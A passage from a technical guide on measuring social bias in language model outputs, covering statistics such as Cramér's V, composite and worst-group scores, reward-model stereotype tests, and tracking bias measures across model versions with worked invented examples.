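Some differences are easier to see in categories than in words. A model might give women and men different occupations, and the individual job titles might each be too rare to stand out. The evaluator can sort the occupations into categories and count how often each group has each one. Cramér's V measures how strongly group and category are related:

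V = √[χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1))].

Here n is the number of characters, and k and r are the numbers of columns and rows in the table. The chi-squared statistic, χ², measures how far the counts are from those expected if group and occupation were unrelated. It is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all the cells.

Suppose 200 of 500 invented characters from one group work in caring jobs, compared with 100 of 500 from another. If group and job type were unrelated, we would expect 150 characters in caring jobs in each group. The chi-squared statistic is 47.6, and Cramér's V is √(47.6 / 1,000) ≈ 0.22.

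A value of 0 means no association. With two groups and two categories, 1 means that knowing the group is enough to know the category. How to interpret values in between depends on the table's size. When the smaller of k − 1 and r − 1 is 3, Cao and colleagues treat values below 0.06 as low and above 0.29 as very high. They use such thresholds to rescale V so that they can compare tables of different sizes.

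Cramér's V has the same small-sample problem as the divergence. With 50 names, 20 occupations and 1,000 characters, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.22. Shuffling the labels gives a baseline for this measure as well.

The choice of categories can also hide a difference. Cao and colleagues combined "nurse" and "doctor" under healthcare but recorded the original terms. If a model made all its female healthcare workers nurses and all its male ones doctors, the combined category would hide that difference. V doesn't show which group has which jobs, so the evaluator should report the table too.

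### Discovering associations in stories

Comparing single words can miss traits that a story conveys through events. For example, a character might check the door three times without the word "anxious" appearing. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2026) compares traits instead of words.

They asked three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen3-8B, for stories of up to ten sentences. Each story took place in one of 87 locations, such as a hospital or a courthouse, and featured one or two characters. Names signalled gender, while the prompts stated race and religion. For each model and type of prompt, the two-character version produced more than 29,000 stories. The analysis then had three stages:

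1. **Extracting traits.** A larger model, Qwen3-32B, listed each character's defining traits, checked them against the story and split compound ones. Software then merged phrases with similar meanings.
2. **Finding differences.** For each type of location, the researchers kept a trait if a chi-squared test gave a p-value below 0.05 and the trait had a distinctiveness score above zero.
3. **Removing definitions.** Qwen3-32B discarded traits that could only ever apply to one group, such as "female" for women.

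In a manual check of 50 stories, 93% of the extracted traits were judged correct, and the model had captured 98.6% of the relevant ones.

The descriptions depended on who else was in the story. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote about a woman as the only character, her most distinctive traits included "determined" in law, economics and sport. When the story also had a man, her traits included "nervous" and "anxious", while he was described as "supportive". An evaluation that used only one-character stories would have missed this contrast. In those stories, the strongest racial associations included "entrepreneur" for Black and Middle Eastern characters and "nostalgic" for White and Asian characters.

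Pan and colleagues also asked for stories about negative experiences, in which traits such as "struggles to communicate" for Asian characters and "experiences racial scrutiny" became more common. They conclude that negative prompts consistently produce the most associations, but their counts support this mainly for gender, where the number of associations rose from 277 to 524 for women and from 167 to 329 for men. The number fell slightly for Asian, Middle Eastern and Buddhist characters.

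The number of associations makes the differences sound larger than they are. The distinctiveness score of trait T for group A is

S(T, A) = (n_A − n_min) / N_A,

where n_A is the number of trait lists for group A that contain the trait, N_A is the total number of lists for that group, and n_min is the lowest count for any other group. The 2025 version of *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* reports the average scores. In one-character stories, they ranged from 0.0018 for men to 0.0062 for Buddhists. The typical association therefore involved only about 2 to 6 extra stories per thousand.

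The score also compares each group only with the group that has the trait least often, so a trait can count as distinctive for several groups at once. That is how "nostalgic" could be among the top associations for both White and Asian characters.

Some of the weaker associations may be due to chance. The researchers tested each trait separately at the 0.05 level. If no trait really differed between groups, the p-values below 0.05 would average about 0.025. In one-character stories, the average was 0.024 for men and 0.020 for women. For the four religions it was about 0.010, which is much stronger evidence of real differences. However, some of these differences may reflect religious belief and practice rather than bias, since the top associations include Buddhists who meditate and Christians who trust in God.

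### Deciding which differences are warranted

The main objection to comparing words is that some differences are accurate or wanted. A story about a Mexican family may well mention Spanish, and a Muslim user who asks for a character like herself may want her to wear a headscarf. If an evaluator counts every such word as bias, a developer could improve the result by making all the characters alike.

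Automatic filters don't fully separate stereotypes from facts about a group. The filter in the Bias Association Discovery Framework removes a trait only if it can't apply to anyone outside the group. It keeps meditation as a trait of Buddhists, for example, because other people meditate too. A filter that removed more traits might remove stereotypes along with the facts.

People can sort the top words into categories such as group labels, details that the prompt called for, stereotypes and unclear cases. At least two people should code each word independently, and some of the coders should belong to the group being described. They should see the word in example sentences, because it can be warranted in one text and not in another. A headscarf is a reasonable detail in a story about a woman getting ready for the mosque, but less reasonable as a standard feature of Middle Eastern women, many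 of whom are not Muslim or don't wear one. The developer can then recalculate the divergence and its baseline without the words that the coders considered warranted.

Coders can disagree about what counts as a stereotype, so it helps to compare the model's texts with what people write. If members of both groups answer the same prompts about themselves, the evaluator can calculate the log-odds difference for each word in the human texts and subtract it:

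excess difference = δ_model − δ_human.

If the difference between X and Y in mentions of Spanish were about the same among real people as among the model's characters, the excess would be near zero. If real members of both groups called themselves resilient equally often, the whole difference of 1.74 in the invented example would be excess. The human texts should be self-descriptions, since people also stereotype when they imagine having another identity. There should also be enough of them to estimate the human difference precisely, because the uncertainty in both the human and model differences carries over into the excess.

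An evaluator can compare facts such as religion or occupation with real-world base rates. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to invent profiles of people and compared the results with population figures. When the prompt stated the person's race, GPT-4o mini made 98% of the Asian profiles Buddhist, and Llama-3.1-70B made all the Black and Hispanic profiles Christian. A single Asian Buddhist or Black Christian profile would be unremarkable because there are many such people, but the models distort the population by giving nearly everyone in a group the same religion.

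Wang and colleagues also show why comparing groups with each other isn't enough. GPT-4o mini described almost everyone as politically liberal, whatever their race or gender, so the groups hardly differed. But the profiles were far from the real distribution of political views.

Matching base rates is not always the right goal. Wang and colleagues warn that relying only on real data can reinforce existing inequalities. A model that assigned occupations in proportion to today's workforce would make most of its nurses women and most of its engineers men, which might be right for a simulated survey but not for a children's book. Base rates also exist only for things that someone can count. There is no official figure for how many members of a group are resilient, so for words like "resilient" the evaluator has to rely on coders and human-written text.

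## Reading the three measures together

In the invented example, version 2 appears less biased on one measure and more biased on the other two. The sentiment gap fell from 0.20 to 0.02, but the difference in stereotype frequency rose from 20 to 24 percentage points and the descriptor divergence rose from 0.03 to 0.06.

A bias profile reports these measures side by side for each group, without merging them. Version 1's profile is easy to interpret because all three measures show a difference between the groups. When only some do, the combination suggests what the model may be doing and what to check next.

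### Four combinations and how to check them

When the tone is equal for two groups but the descriptors differ, it is usually a sign of positive stereotyping. Version 2 fits this pattern because it writes almost as warmly about X as about Y but uses "resilient" six times as often for X. The next step is to have people sort the distinguishing words for both X and Y, because some kinds of praise help more than others. If a model's reference letters call X resilient and Y brilliant, both letters are warm, but Y's will help more with an application for a research job.

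If tone differs between groups but few listed stereotypes appear, the model may be hostile in ways the list doesn't cover. The group's name may also affect the score, or the stories about one group may be sadder. The easiest check is to swap the group terms in the same texts and score them again. If the texts originally about X still score lower, regard helps to separate the other two explanations. If regard is also lower for X, the evaluator should read the lowest-scoring texts about X and look for associations to add to the list. A model that consistently writes sadder stories about one group also treats the groups differently, even if it never insults anyone.

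If stereotype frequency falls but the descriptor measure stays the same, the model may have replaced the listed words with others that convey the same idea. The evaluator can use log-odds to compare the old and new versions' texts about X, and do the same for Y. Words that became more common only for X are possible replacements. If coders judge that some of them express the old stereotype, the evaluator should add those words to the list and recount both versions.

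An unchanged divergence does not prove substitution, however, because the listed words may have contributed very little to it. Suppose the divergence is 0.060 in both versions. If the listed words contributed 0.010 of it before and nothing now, other words must have made up the difference. If they contributed only 0.0005 before, the total would be about the same whether or not other words replaced them.

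When all three measures are similar across groups, the model may be treating the groups evenly, but it may also be refusing the difficult prompts or writing bland texts that hardly mention the group. The evaluator can compare refusal rates by group and check whether the texts are shorter, less varied or less specific than the previous version's.

The test itself may also be too easy. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, found that BBQ barely distinguished ten recent models, because they nearly always gave neutral answers. Differences between models accounted for 0.5% of the variance in scores, which rose to 10.8% when the researchers added six older or smaller models. An evaluator can check for this problem by running the whole procedure on a model with known biases. If the measures are level for that model too, they are not sensitive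 enough.

### How far bias measures agree

Bias measures often disagree, and not always for a clear reason. In *ROBBIE*, an early large comparison, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested base models such as GPT-2 and the first LLaMA on several sets of prompts. A classifier labelled each continuation for toxicity or negative regard. The bias score was the percentage of groups whose rate of negative text might, given the uncertainty, be higher than the model's overall rate.

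The least biased of the 17 models and settings differed by prompt set. On BOLD, the largest BLOOM model did best, with a score of 52%. The same model scored 75% on AdvPromptSet, a collection of provocative online comments, and tied for second worst. LLaMA did best on AdvPromptSet, and the smallest version of the chatbot BlenderBot 3 did best on HolisticBiasR, a set of templates.

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, measured the agreement between three prompt-based metrics across ten models. The correlation was 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias. They attribute these low correlations to differences in the prompts' grammar, wording and origin, how provocative the prompts are, which groups they cover, and how each metric defines bias. When they paraphrased the prompts and selected the combinations with the highest agreement,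 the correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.98 respectively. This shows that the choice of prompts strongly affects agreement, but it is weaker evidence that the metrics measure the same thing, because a search through many combinations on only ten models could find high correlations by chance.

The study by Guey and colleagues is more recent and covers more methods. They rebuilt ten bias tests, including Marked Personas and BOLD, and ran them on ten models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of the tests detected gender bias related to occupations, but those eight did not rank the models similarly. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and random rankings would average 0.12.

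The models may have been too similar to rank, and most of the tests were unreliable, with only 12 to 40 items each. Guey and colleagues estimate that their Marked Personas test would need about 248 prompts instead of 40 to rank such similar models reliably. However, the tests agreed no better on the six weaker models, even though those models differed more in ability. Guey and colleagues therefore think the tests are more likely to measure different things than to measure one thing badly, but the comparison was too small to rule out weak agreement.

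The direction of the bias depended on the kind of test. On a scale where positive scores mean favouring men or following stereotypes, the models averaged +0.57 when they wrote personas. When they chose between equally qualified job candidates, they averaged −0.37, favouring women. BOLD's sentiment score was close to zero, at −0.04. The scales are not strictly comparable, but these results resemble the pattern in which tone is equal but descriptors differ.

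Other recent studies also found that bias in one setting is a poor guide to bias in another:

- *MIRAGE* (2026) tested six models for anti-Muslim bias. The scores of individual prompts correlated at 0.61 between direct answers and answers that followed step-by-step reasoning, but at only 0.34 between direct answers and agentic tasks.
- In the Nepali study, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models*, a model's agreement with a stereotype was a poor predictor of bias in the text it generated. The correlation was weak and often negative.

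There are exceptions. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduces a measure based on how a model represents concepts internally. On two Gemma models, this measure had a correlation close to 1 with an established measure of bias in outputs. Yet that established measure had a correlation of −0.6 with another established one.

A single change to a model can also move two measures of stereotyping in opposite directions. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Compressing Llama-3.1-8B to three bits per number lowered the share of pairs in which it preferred the stereotypical sentence from 73.4% to 66.7% (50% is neutral), but raised its bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions from 3.8 to 13.0. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell from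 63.1% to 42.6%, so some of the change may reflect a loss of ability.

### Building a composite score

A composite score turns the profile into a single number. The evaluator rescales each measure, chooses weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted results. One way to rescale a measure is to divide it by a reference value, the size of difference that should count as 1. Lower scores are better.

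| Invented example | Reference value | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment gap | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Difference in stereotype frequency | 25 points | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Descriptor divergence above baseline | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Composite with equal weights | | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Composite with weights of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Version 2 looks better when the three measures have equal weights, but version 1 looks better when sentiment has a weight of 0.10 and the other two have 0.45 each. If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, the order changes when sentiment has a weight of about 0.20. The data don't determine whether sentiment's weight should be above or below that value.

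The choice of reference value has the same effect as a weight. If the developer had used 0.50 for sentiment instead of 0.20, the equally weighted composites would be 0.50 and 0.53, and version 1 would win. *What are the best systems?* (2022) used simulated scores to demonstrate the problem. Doubling the scores on one task severely distorted a ranking based on averages but had no effect on one based on ranks.

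There are no standard reference values. Truong and colleagues examined Marked Personas, the sentiment comparison by Huang and colleagues, and a measure based on emotion words. They found that these three measures use incomparable scales and lack both clear thresholds for acceptable results and clear guidance on whether they can be combined.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes other ways to rescale, including ranking and min–max rescaling. Ranking discards how far apart the models are. Min–max rescaling gives the lowest value 0 and the highest 1, which can exaggerate small differences. With only two versions, every measure becomes 0 for one and 1 for the other. With equal weights, version 1 would then score 0.33 and version 2 0.67, and the 4-point change in stereotype frequency, which may be due to chance, would count as much as the large fall in the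 sentiment gap.

A combined score can also contain weights that readers don't notice. The overall bias score in ROBBIE is a weighted average across five prompt sets. The published figures are consistent with weighting each set by its number of groups, which would give HolisticBiasR about 92% of the weight. OPT-175B's overall score was 83.3%, close to its 84.5% on HolisticBiasR, although its scores on the other sets ranged from 50% to 84%.

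### The case for a single number

The OECD lists good reasons to use composites anyway. They are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, make progress easier to follow, and help the public hold institutions to account. A profile of three measures is manageable, but ten groups, three measures and five writing tasks produce 150 results per model, too many to read when comparing dozens of candidates.

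Choosing which version to release also involves a trade-off between the measures, even if nobody writes it down. If the developer states how much weight each measure gets, other people can criticise that trade-off. Publishing the weights before seeing the results also makes it harder for the developer to emphasise whichever measure happened to improve.

The main objection to a composite score, according to the OECD, is that its weights are arbitrary. A composite can also hide a serious failure in one area and make it harder to see what needs fixing. Combining measures would give a more reliable estimate if they all measured the same thing, but the low correlations between bias metrics make that doubtful.

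Composites can also be easy to improve by changing only some of the measures. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that the arithmetic mean is among the rules for combining scores that are most vulnerable to large gains on a few tasks. In the invented example, version 2 has a better composite with equal weights only because of the sentiment gap.

Some composites penalise large failures more heavily than an average does. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, measures the distance of the results from an ideal of zero. In the invented example, a simple form of this calculation gives √(1.00² + 0.80² + 0.30²) ≈ 1.32 for version 1 and √(0.10² + 0.96² + 0.60²) ≈ 1.14 for version 2. A reader who saw only the 1.14 still wouldn't know that stereotypes were version 2's main problem.

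A composite score is therefore most useful as a summary published alongside the full profile. The developer should state the weights, the reference values, and the range of weights over which the conclusion holds.

### When opposite biases cancel

An average across social categories can hide biases that point in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports this in reward models, which score possible answers during RLHF and so influence what a language model learns to write.

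They gave the reward models pairs of sentences from a dataset called StereoSet, one following a stereotype and the other contradicting it, and recorded which scored higher. They reported the results as log-odds, where 0 means no preference and negative values mean a preference for the stereotype. For Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded reward models, the results were:

| Category | Pairs | Log-odds | Share of pairs in which the anti-stereotype won |
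|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All pairs | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The overall result looks almost perfectly neutral only because preferences for stereotypes about gender and profession offset preferences against stereotypes about race and religion. The religion result is uncertain because there were so few pairs. The gender preference also appeared in other models, with 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferring gender stereotypes and none significantly preferring the opposite.

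Reporting the categories separately would reveal the cancellation, but not every problem. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on a second dataset, WinoGender, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth. Across the 16 reward models, the correlation between the two tests' rankings of gender bias was only 0.38, which could be due to chance.

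Another of the five reward models, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes more than the others, but it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Both this preference and its overall preference for anti-stereotypes disappeared when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. The study tested only how reward models score sentences, so their effect on what language models write after training with them remains unknown.

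Averaging different tests can cause the same cancellation. In the study by Guey and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged +0.04, although it scored +0.65 on personas, in the direction of the stereotype, and −0.51 on a test of whether it agreed with statements about men and women.

Averaging absolute values would hide the direction of each bias, so it is better to give the signed result for every category.

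### Averages and the worst-off group

An average across groups can also hide a large difference for one group. Suppose a model's stereotype frequency is 2 points higher for three groups than for the comparison group, and 26 points higher for a fourth. The average difference is 8 points, the same as for a model with an 8-point difference for every group.

ROBBIE includes a case where an average improved while the spread across groups appeared to get worse. Esiobu and colleagues applied self-debiasing, a method that makes biased words less likely during generation, to the largest BlenderBot 3. On one set of prompts, the model's average toxicity fell from 19.3% to 17.9%, while the share of groups with a possibly elevated rate rose from 64% to 71%. However, the researchers used a tenth of the prompts for some of the self-debiasing tests. Their score counts a group whenever the upper end of its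 confidence interval exceeds the overall rate. Smaller samples widen these intervals, so they can raise the score even if the model hasn't changed. Human ratings suggested that the method could reduce bias in this model.

Worst-group reporting gives the result for the group with the largest difference. It would distinguish the two invented models, at 26 and 8 points. But it leaves out the other groups, so a model with a difference of 26 points for all four would look the same as one with that difference for a single group. If the evaluator also picks the worst group separately for each measure, one group may have the worst sentiment and another the worst stereotype frequency, and a composite of the two would describe neither group.

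Worst-group results also tend to be too high. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups, such as the highest value minus the lowest, exaggerate those differences because they include random error. Suppose a model uses stereotypes in 30% of texts about each of ten groups. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ on average by about 6 percentage points with 500 independent texts per group, and by about 20 with 50.

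For the variance between groups, the size of the error is known:

expected variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

The evaluator can therefore subtract an estimate of the last term. Bootstrap resampling adds random error a second time, so Lum, Zhang and Bower subtract that as well. When they applied this correction to predictions of people's incomes, differences between groups that had seemed statistically significant no longer were. When comparing worst groups, the evaluator should at least use equal sample sizes and show each group's confidence interval.

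### Dominance and thresholds

One version dominates another if it is better on every measure. Any composite with positive weights then ranks it higher, so the choice of weights doesn't affect their order. The requirement that a dominant version rank higher is called weak Pareto, and *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the basic requirements for combining rankings fairly.

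In the invented example, version 2 has the smaller sentiment gap and version 1 has the smaller descriptor divergence, so neither is better overall.

The drawback is that dominance becomes rarer as the number of measures grows. If two versions were equally likely to win on each measure and the measures were unrelated, one would dominate the other in one of every 4 comparisons with three measures, but in only one of every 512 with ten. Differences that could be due to chance shouldn't count as wins, which makes dominance rarer still.

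Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting, which prefers whichever of two models does better on more measures, can produce cycles. They compared models on accuracy, response time and answer length in a test of formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects, adding another model reversed the order of two existing ones. The paper also identifies conditions under which majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

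Thresholds are more practical when the developer has to decide whether to release a model. The developer sets a limit for each measure, and a version has to meet all of them, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Suppose the limits are a sentiment gap of 0.05, a stereotype difference of 10 points and a divergence of 0.04. Version 1 meets only the divergence limit, and version 2 meets only the sentiment limit. Version 2 would miss that limit too if the whole confidence interval had to be below 0.05, because the interval's upper end is 0.051.

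A pass or fail doesn't show how far a result is from the limit. A stereotype difference of 10.1 points fails just as one of 40 does, and a developer has no reason to improve a result that already passes. The choice of limits is also as open to dispute as the choice of weights. Truong and colleagues recommend setting priorities by the likelihood and severity of each harm, with input from the affected communities. They note that stereotyped physical descriptions may matter more in a creative writing assistant for young people than in healthcare. The developer should set the limits before seeing the results, and publish the measurements as well as the passes and failures.

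### A reporting table

A reporting table should give each group's result as well as the difference between groups, state the denominator for every rate, and list refusals in a separate row. In the hiring test by Guey and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every question, so it had no bias score on that test.

The developer should publish the table with the model snapshot's date, the prompts, the sampling settings, the stereotype list and the top distinguishing words for each group. Studies with more groups need a set of rows for each comparison. A real table would also include a confidence interval for the descriptor divergence.

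| Invented example | Calculation | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per group | One text of 100 words for each | 500 | 500 |
| Refusal rate for X and Y | Share of all prompts | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Average sentiment for X and Y | VADER, from −1 to 1 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.82 and 0.84 |
| Sentiment gap | Y minus X, with 95% margin | 0.20 ± 0.043 | 0.02 ± 0.031 |
| Stereotype frequency for X and Y | Share of answered prompts with at least one listed stereotype of X | 30% and 10% | 34% and 10% |
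| Difference in stereotype frequency | X minus Y, with 95% margin | 20 ± 4.8 points | 24 ± 4.9 points |
| Descriptor divergence above baseline | Jensen–Shannon divergence minus the average for shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Next check | Based on the combination of results | Read the lowest-scoring texts about X | Sort the distinguishing words for X and Y |

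## Tracking the measures across model versions

A bias profile describes one version of a model, and developers release new versions every few months. If a measure changes between versions, the cause could be a change in the model, a change in the test, or chance. The evaluator can rule out a change in the test by keeping it the same, and can estimate the effect of chance by repeating it.

### Freezing the test and keeping the texts

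Before the first run, the evaluator fixes everything except the model:

- **Prompts:** the exact wording, including the group terms and names.
- **Settings:** the temperature, the maximum length, and any standing instructions that precede the user's request.
- **Word lists:** the stereotype list, the labels to remove before counting words, and the prior for the log-odds calculation.
- **Scorers:** the exact version of each word list, classifier or judging model, and the instructions for the judge.

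In *Auditing a Moving Target*, a 13-month audit of how language models choose startups to fund, Facchini (2026) saved every prompt as the model received it. The 2025 and 2026 files were byte-for-byte identical, so a change in wording couldn't explain a change in the results.

Each run also needs a record of the date, the model name the evaluator requested, and the name the provider's system returned. Facchini didn't store the returned names in 2025. Billing records help confirm the identity of three of the four models tested that year, but the only evidence for the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, is the code from that run.

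A judging model can change too, because its provider may update or retire it. A simple check is to score the same small set of old texts at every release, since a change in their scores means the judging model has changed.

The evaluator should keep every text, not just the scores. Suppose the developer in the invented example replaces VADER with a better classifier when version 3 comes out. Comparing version 3's classifier scores with version 2's VADER scores would be meaningless, but the developer can run the new classifier on the saved texts from all three versions. The developer may not be able to generate those texts again. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service.

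Saved texts also allow comparisons that nobody planned. In *The Moving Target*, an audit of open models, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) stored the number of correct answers on each test but not the answers themselves, so they couldn't compare successive model generations question by question.

If coders add words to the stereotype list because they were common in version 2's texts, recounting those same texts will tend to make version 2 look worse. New texts from both versions give a fairer comparison, and the developer can also report results for the old list.

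### Rerunning the same snapshot

If an evaluator runs the same snapshot twice, the results differ slightly because the model chooses its words partly at random. The size of these differences is the noise floor. A change between versions that is no larger than the noise floor is not evidence that the model has changed.

Suppose the evaluator runs one snapshot several times and the results have a standard deviation of s. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so about 95% of differences will be smaller than

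1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s.

With only five reruns, the estimate of s is itself uncertain, and the multiplier rises to about 3.9.

A single rerun is often not enough to tell whether a model has changed. Facchini repeated part of the audit after five weeks, using the same model names, code and settings. One measured effect barely moved in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 0.37 to 0.38, but rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. With only one repeat, Facchini could not tell whether Claude had changed or simply varies a lot between runs.

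It helps to spread the reruns over several days and alternate between the versions. If the evaluator tests all of version 1 on Monday and all of version 2 on Tuesday, a temporary problem with the provider's servers could look like a difference between versions.

The noise floor from reruns with the same prompts helps to establish whether the model's behaviour changed on those prompts, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. The bootstrap over prompts measures that dependence, and its interval indicates whether the change would probably hold for similar prompts.

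### Testing the change between versions

In the invented example, each version has a margin of error for its sentiment gap and its difference in stereotype frequency. If the developer treats the versions as independent, the margin for the change between two versions is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For sentiment, this is √(0.043² + 0.031²) = 0.053.

| Invented example | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% margin | Larger than chance? |
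|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment gap | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 ± 0.053 | Yes |
| Difference in stereotype frequency | 20 points | 24 points | +4 ± 6.9 points | No |
| Descriptor divergence above baseline | 0.03 | 0.06 | +0.03 | Needs a separate test |

The fall in the sentiment gap is a real change in the scores, although VADER's ceiling exaggerates its size. The rise in stereotypes could be due to chance, but a real change is also possible, because the interval runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 10.9. The developer would need about 3,000 prompts instead of 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 4 points.

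Both versions answered the same prompts, so a paired calculation can give a more precise result. For each prompt i, the developer calculates

dᵢ = (Y₂ᵢ − X₂ᵢ) − (Y₁ᵢ − X₁ᵢ),

where Y₂ᵢ is the score of version 2's text about Y, and so on. The average of these values is the change in the gap, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √500. The same method works for stereotype frequency if a text scores 1 when it contains a listed stereotype and 0 when it doesn't. If prompts that produce a large gap in one version tend to do so in the other, this margin will be narrower than the one in the table.

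The divergence isn't an average over prompts, so it needs a different test. The developer can shuffle again, this time swapping the version labels within each prompt and keeping the texts about X and Y together.

The comparison also has to cover the same prompts. Karanikolopoulos, Papadakos and colleagues, in *D2.4 Report on Benchmarking and Analysis*, tested several generations of Meta's Llama models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one version follows a stereotype and the other does not. They counted an answer only if the model made the same choice after they reversed the order of the options. The results for the largest instruction-tuned models were:

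| Model | Stereotypical choices | Share of pairs with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 74.4% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.5% | 60.7% |

Stereotyping appears to rise and then fall, but each figure covers a different selection of pairs, so some of the change could come from the selection instead of the model. Recalculating the rate for the pairs that all three models answered consistently would remove this problem, though the result would apply only to those pairs.

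### Keeping some prompts private

The prompts in a public test can end up in the training data of later models. A developer can also train a model repeatedly against its own test until the score improves. In both cases, the model may learn to handle those particular prompts without becoming less biased in general.

Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Benchmark*, investigated this possibility with BBQ. They took questions that can't be answered from the text, so a model should say that it doesn't know. A language model turned each short scenario into longer, more realistic ones and reworded the question. Across eight models, the average share of definite answers rose from 24% to 54% for gender, race, religion and nationality, and from 30% to 61% for age, disability, appearance and income. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share for the first four categories rose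 from 7% to 63%.

Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues suggest that the models learned the format of the benchmark instead of learning to be fair. But the longer scenarios may have been harder, or may have contained hints that made some questions answerable. The researchers used three other language models to check that the questions were still unanswerable, but two human annotators agreed with those checks only 71% to 89% of the time. The experiment shows that a good BBQ score doesn't carry over to rewritten questions, but it doesn't show why.

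The developer in the invented example could set aside 100 of the 500 prompts and never use them to guide training. If a new version improves on the other 400 but not on the private 100, the developer has probably trained it to do well on those 400 in particular. But a small private set detects only large differences. With 100 prompts, the margin would be about 15 points for stereotypes and about 0.12 for the change in the sentiment gap, which is small enough to confirm a fall of 0.18. If the evaluator sends the private prompts to an outside provider, the provider may store them, so they need replacing occasionally.

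### Alert thresholds

An alert threshold is the smallest deterioration that should make somebody investigate. The developer needs a separate threshold for each measure because their scales differ. In the invented example, suppose the thresholds are an increase of 0.05 in the sentiment gap, 5 points in the difference in stereotype frequency, and 0.02 in the divergence. The developer could then apply these rules:

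- **Raise an alert** if the increase is above the threshold and its confidence interval excludes zero.
- **Take no action** if the whole interval is below the threshold.
- **Collect more texts** in all other cases.

Sentiment requires no action. Stereotype frequency rose by only 4 points, but the interval extends to 10.9, so the developer needs more texts. The divergence rose by more than its threshold and will trigger an alert if the shuffling test shows that the increase is larger than chance would produce.

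Testing three measures for ten groups means 30 tests per release, which at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.5 false positives even if nothing had changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is useful here as well. The developer should also compare each version with a fixed early version, not only with the previous one. If stereotyping rose by 3 points in each of four releases, no single increase would reach the 5-point threshold, but the total increase would be 12 points.

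A threshold can also apply to the level of a measure. In their study of generated personas, Cao and colleagues suggest requiring a bias score below 1.0 before release. All 12 models they tested would pass if this limit applied to the average of each model's 16 scores, but all 12 would fail if it applied to each score separately.

### Warmer replies with more stereotypes: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

An early comparison of two model generations shows why the measures should be tracked separately. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 everyday messages in ten varieties of English, including Indian, Jamaican and African American English, and asked both models to match the style of each message in their replies. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales.

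GPT-4's average rating for stereotyping was 18% higher than GPT-3.5's. An evaluator who tracked only tone would have recorded an improvement, because GPT-4's average ratings were also 6% higher for both warmth and friendliness and 10% higher for understanding the message.

Tracking only the gap between groups would also have been misleading. The gap shrank because the stereotyping rating rose by 39% in replies to speakers of standard American and British English, compared with 14% in replies to speakers of the other eight varieties.

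The result applies only to replies that imitate the user's style. Asking GPT-3.5 to imitate had already raised its stereotyping rating by 9%, and Fleisig and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without this instruction. The percentages describe changes in average ratings, not in how often stereotypes appeared. At most two people rated each reply, and most raters lived in Europe or North America. The study measured how the models wrote to speakers of each variety, which may differ from how the models would describe those speakers.

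### A fall and a rebound: GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Cao and colleagues followed one company's models for longer, using a method they call the Persona Brainstorm Audit. They asked 12 models to "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" and to give each invented person a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education level, occupation and main interest. They collected 10,000 unique profiles from each model.

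For each model, the researchers measured how strongly each of the first four attributes was associated with each of the last four, which gave 16 values of Cramér's V. On their rescaled version of the measure, values up to 0.33 are small, up to 0.66 medium, up to 1.0 high, and above that very high.

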